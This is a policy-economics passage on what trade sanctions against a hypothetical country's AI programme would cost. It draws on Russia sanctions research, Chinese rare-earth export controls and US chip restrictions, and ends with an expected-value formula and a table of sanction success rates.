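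The value of trade is only a rough guide to the damage. American imports from China fell by $130 billion in 2025, yet total American goods imports rose by $143 billion as buyers turned to other countries. Imports from Taiwan would be harder to replace, because TSMC's advanced chips have no close substitute. The United States imported $201 billion of goods from the island in 2025, 73 per cent more than the year before. If a conflict over AI stopped those shipments, the loss would be far greater than 10 cents on the dollar.

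The sanctions on Russia are the best recent evidence of how restricting trade with a large supplier affects the coalition that does it. In *Do Sanctions Backfire?*, Rios, Barba and Gianmoena (2026) compared 42 sanctioning countries with estimates of how their economies would have developed had they not joined the sanctions. They found that consumer prices in 2022–2024 were about 7.5 per cent higher than estimated, measured against the gap between actual and estimated prices in 2019–2021, but found no reliable loss of GDP per head. Countries that had relied more on Russian energy had larger price rises and slower growth.

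The 7.5 per cent figure should be read with caution, because the same model puts prices in 2022–2024 only about 2 per cent above the path without sanctions. The larger number arises because prices were about 5 per cent below that path just before the invasion, which suggests that the model did not track them very well. Rios and colleagues also stress that they measure the combined effect of sanctions, Russian supply cuts and government support, though the cause of the higher prices made little difference to households that had to heat their homes.

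### Lost sales and rare earths

The American chip controls have already cost money. Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that new licensing rules would cost it about $8 billion in sales of its H20 chip in a single quarter. The loss to the American economy was smaller than that, because a company that sells fewer chips also spends less on making them.

China's restrictions on raw materials threatened many more industries. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring a licence for each export of seven of them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October it announced controls on five more, and on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. *China's Rare-Earth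 Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) compares this reach beyond China's borders to that of the American rules on chips.

China then suspended the October controls for a year as part of a deal that followed a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the extension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, and that the two governments are still negotiating a wider trade deal. The licences required since April 2025 remain in force.

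China has treated other metals the same way. In 2024 it banned most exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip and weapons makers use. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, but it still forbids sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

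These measures were part of a wider trade conflict, so the chip controls were not their only cause. But they show that a large target can retaliate by withholding exports that foreign factories need. North Korea could not do this, since no foreign factory had to close for lack of its coal. Because the extensions last only two months, China can threaten a new shortage several times a year, and the United States has to weigh that threat whenever it considers tightening its controls.

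### Winners and losers in other countries

Countries outside a dispute often gain from it. China and India together bought almost 75 per cent of Russia's crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26 per cent in 2021, and paid lower prices because Europe had stopped buying. American imports from Vietnam rose by $57 billion in 2025 while those from China fell, though some of that increase may be Chinese goods shipped through Vietnam.

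The target's neighbours are more likely to lose from sanctions. In the simulation by Felbermayr and colleagues (2019), Armenia, which borders Iran, would gain more from an end to the sanctions on Iran than any country except Iran itself. The United States, France and Britain would be barely affected. A country in Armenia's position has little say over UN sanctions beyond its right to consult the Security Council.

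AI sanctions would spread these costs to countries far from the target. A country that rents out computing power could lose customers because of a dispute on another continent. Retaliation can also affect countries outside the dispute. China's suspended rules, for example, would cover a magnet made in a third country with Chinese metal.

### Losing civilian AI

None of the growth studies measure what people lose when they can't use AI, because their data come from before its use was widespread. An invented example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that Country X, the mid-sized state from the earlier hypothetical, has 20 million workers. A quarter of them use AI, and it saves each of them two hours a week, worth $15 an hour. Over 50 working weeks, the time saved is worth

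5 million × 2 × 50 × $15 = $7.5 billion a year

The 5,000 chips that the company in Country X used for its banned run would have cost about $156 million in 2025. Civilians could therefore lose almost fifty times that amount every year, and more as the models improved.

Most of that loss is avoidable. Workers in Country X can use models that run in data centres abroad, so a ban on chip sales alone would have little effect on this work. The loss would come mainly from the ban on renting any foreign computing power, part of the hypothetical's second round. Governments could reduce it by letting people use finished models hosted abroad while forbidding them to rent chips there for training.

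The sanctions would still disrupt some uses. Hospitals might not be allowed to send patient records abroad, so they would need their own machines. If the sanctions also banned software exports from Country X, foreign customers who relied on its models would lose them.

### When would the cost be worth paying?

People who believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction can argue that even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh several years of lost trade, because extinction is permanent and a recession is not. Critics who accept that premise can still object that sanctions don't reduce the risk if they fail to stop the programme, and that the target's people would then suffer both the sanctions and any harm the AI causes.

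A formula makes the disagreement clearer. Sanctions are worth their cost if

*s* × *p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the programme would cause a disaster if nobody intervened, *H* is the harm in dollars, *s* is the chance that sanctions would stop the programme in time, and *C* is the total of the four costs.

If there were a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's output, the expected harm would be $1 trillion. Sanctions that cost $200 billion would then need at least a 20 per cent chance of working in time to justify their cost.

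Estimates of past success rates fall on both sides of that line. The economist Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors counted 34 per cent of the sanctions they examined as successes, but the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined that finding and accepted only 4 per cent (Felbermayr and colleagues, 2019).

| Chance of stopping the programme in time | Where the figure comes from | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
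| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34% | Hufbauer's success rate | $340 billion | +$140 billion |
| 8.5% | The same, if one success in four comes in time | $85 billion | −$115 billion |
| 4% | Pape's success rate | $40 billion | −$160 billion |
| 0% | The programme has already finished | $0 | −$200 billion |

Neither success rate was meant to apply to AI. The cases include sanctions with modest aims, and a government that sees AI as vital to its security would be harder to move than most. Time is also a serious obstacle. The banned run in Country X took 23 days, while sanctions that began in the 2010s and have since ended lasted 2.7 years on average, according to the review by Felbermayr and colleagues. That average leaves out sanctions still in force. The review also cites evidence that targets are less likely to comply with trade sanctions than with financial ones, and that governments are more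 likely to abandon trade sanctions.

If the disaster were much larger, causing $10,000 trillion of harm with the same 1 per cent chance, the sanctions would need only a 0.2 per cent chance of success to justify their cost, and even Pape's rate would be twenty times that. But sanctions with no chance of success would not be justified however large the harm. They could even raise the risk, if they led the target to hide its programme, abandon safety tests or hurry to finish, and the larger the possible disaster, the more damage this would do. For a disaster of this size, a 1-point increase in the chance would add $100 trillion in expected harm.

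The formula can also mislead if governments apply it to a whole package of sanctions. Suppose the expected harm is $1 trillion, and a chip ban costs $10 billion and has a 20 per cent chance of working. Adding a ban on most other trade raises the chance to 25 per cent and the total cost to $210 billion. The package still appears worthwhile, since its expected benefit is $250 billion. But the trade ban adds only $50 billion in expected benefit and costs $200 billion, so the chip ban alone would be better.

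At an expected harm of $100 trillion, those extra 5 points would be worth $5 trillion, well over the cost of the trade ban. The decision would then depend on whether the ban added 5 points, or any. North Korea's offer at Hanoi to close Yongbyon suggests that trade bans can add some bargaining power, but the offer came almost three years after the first ban.
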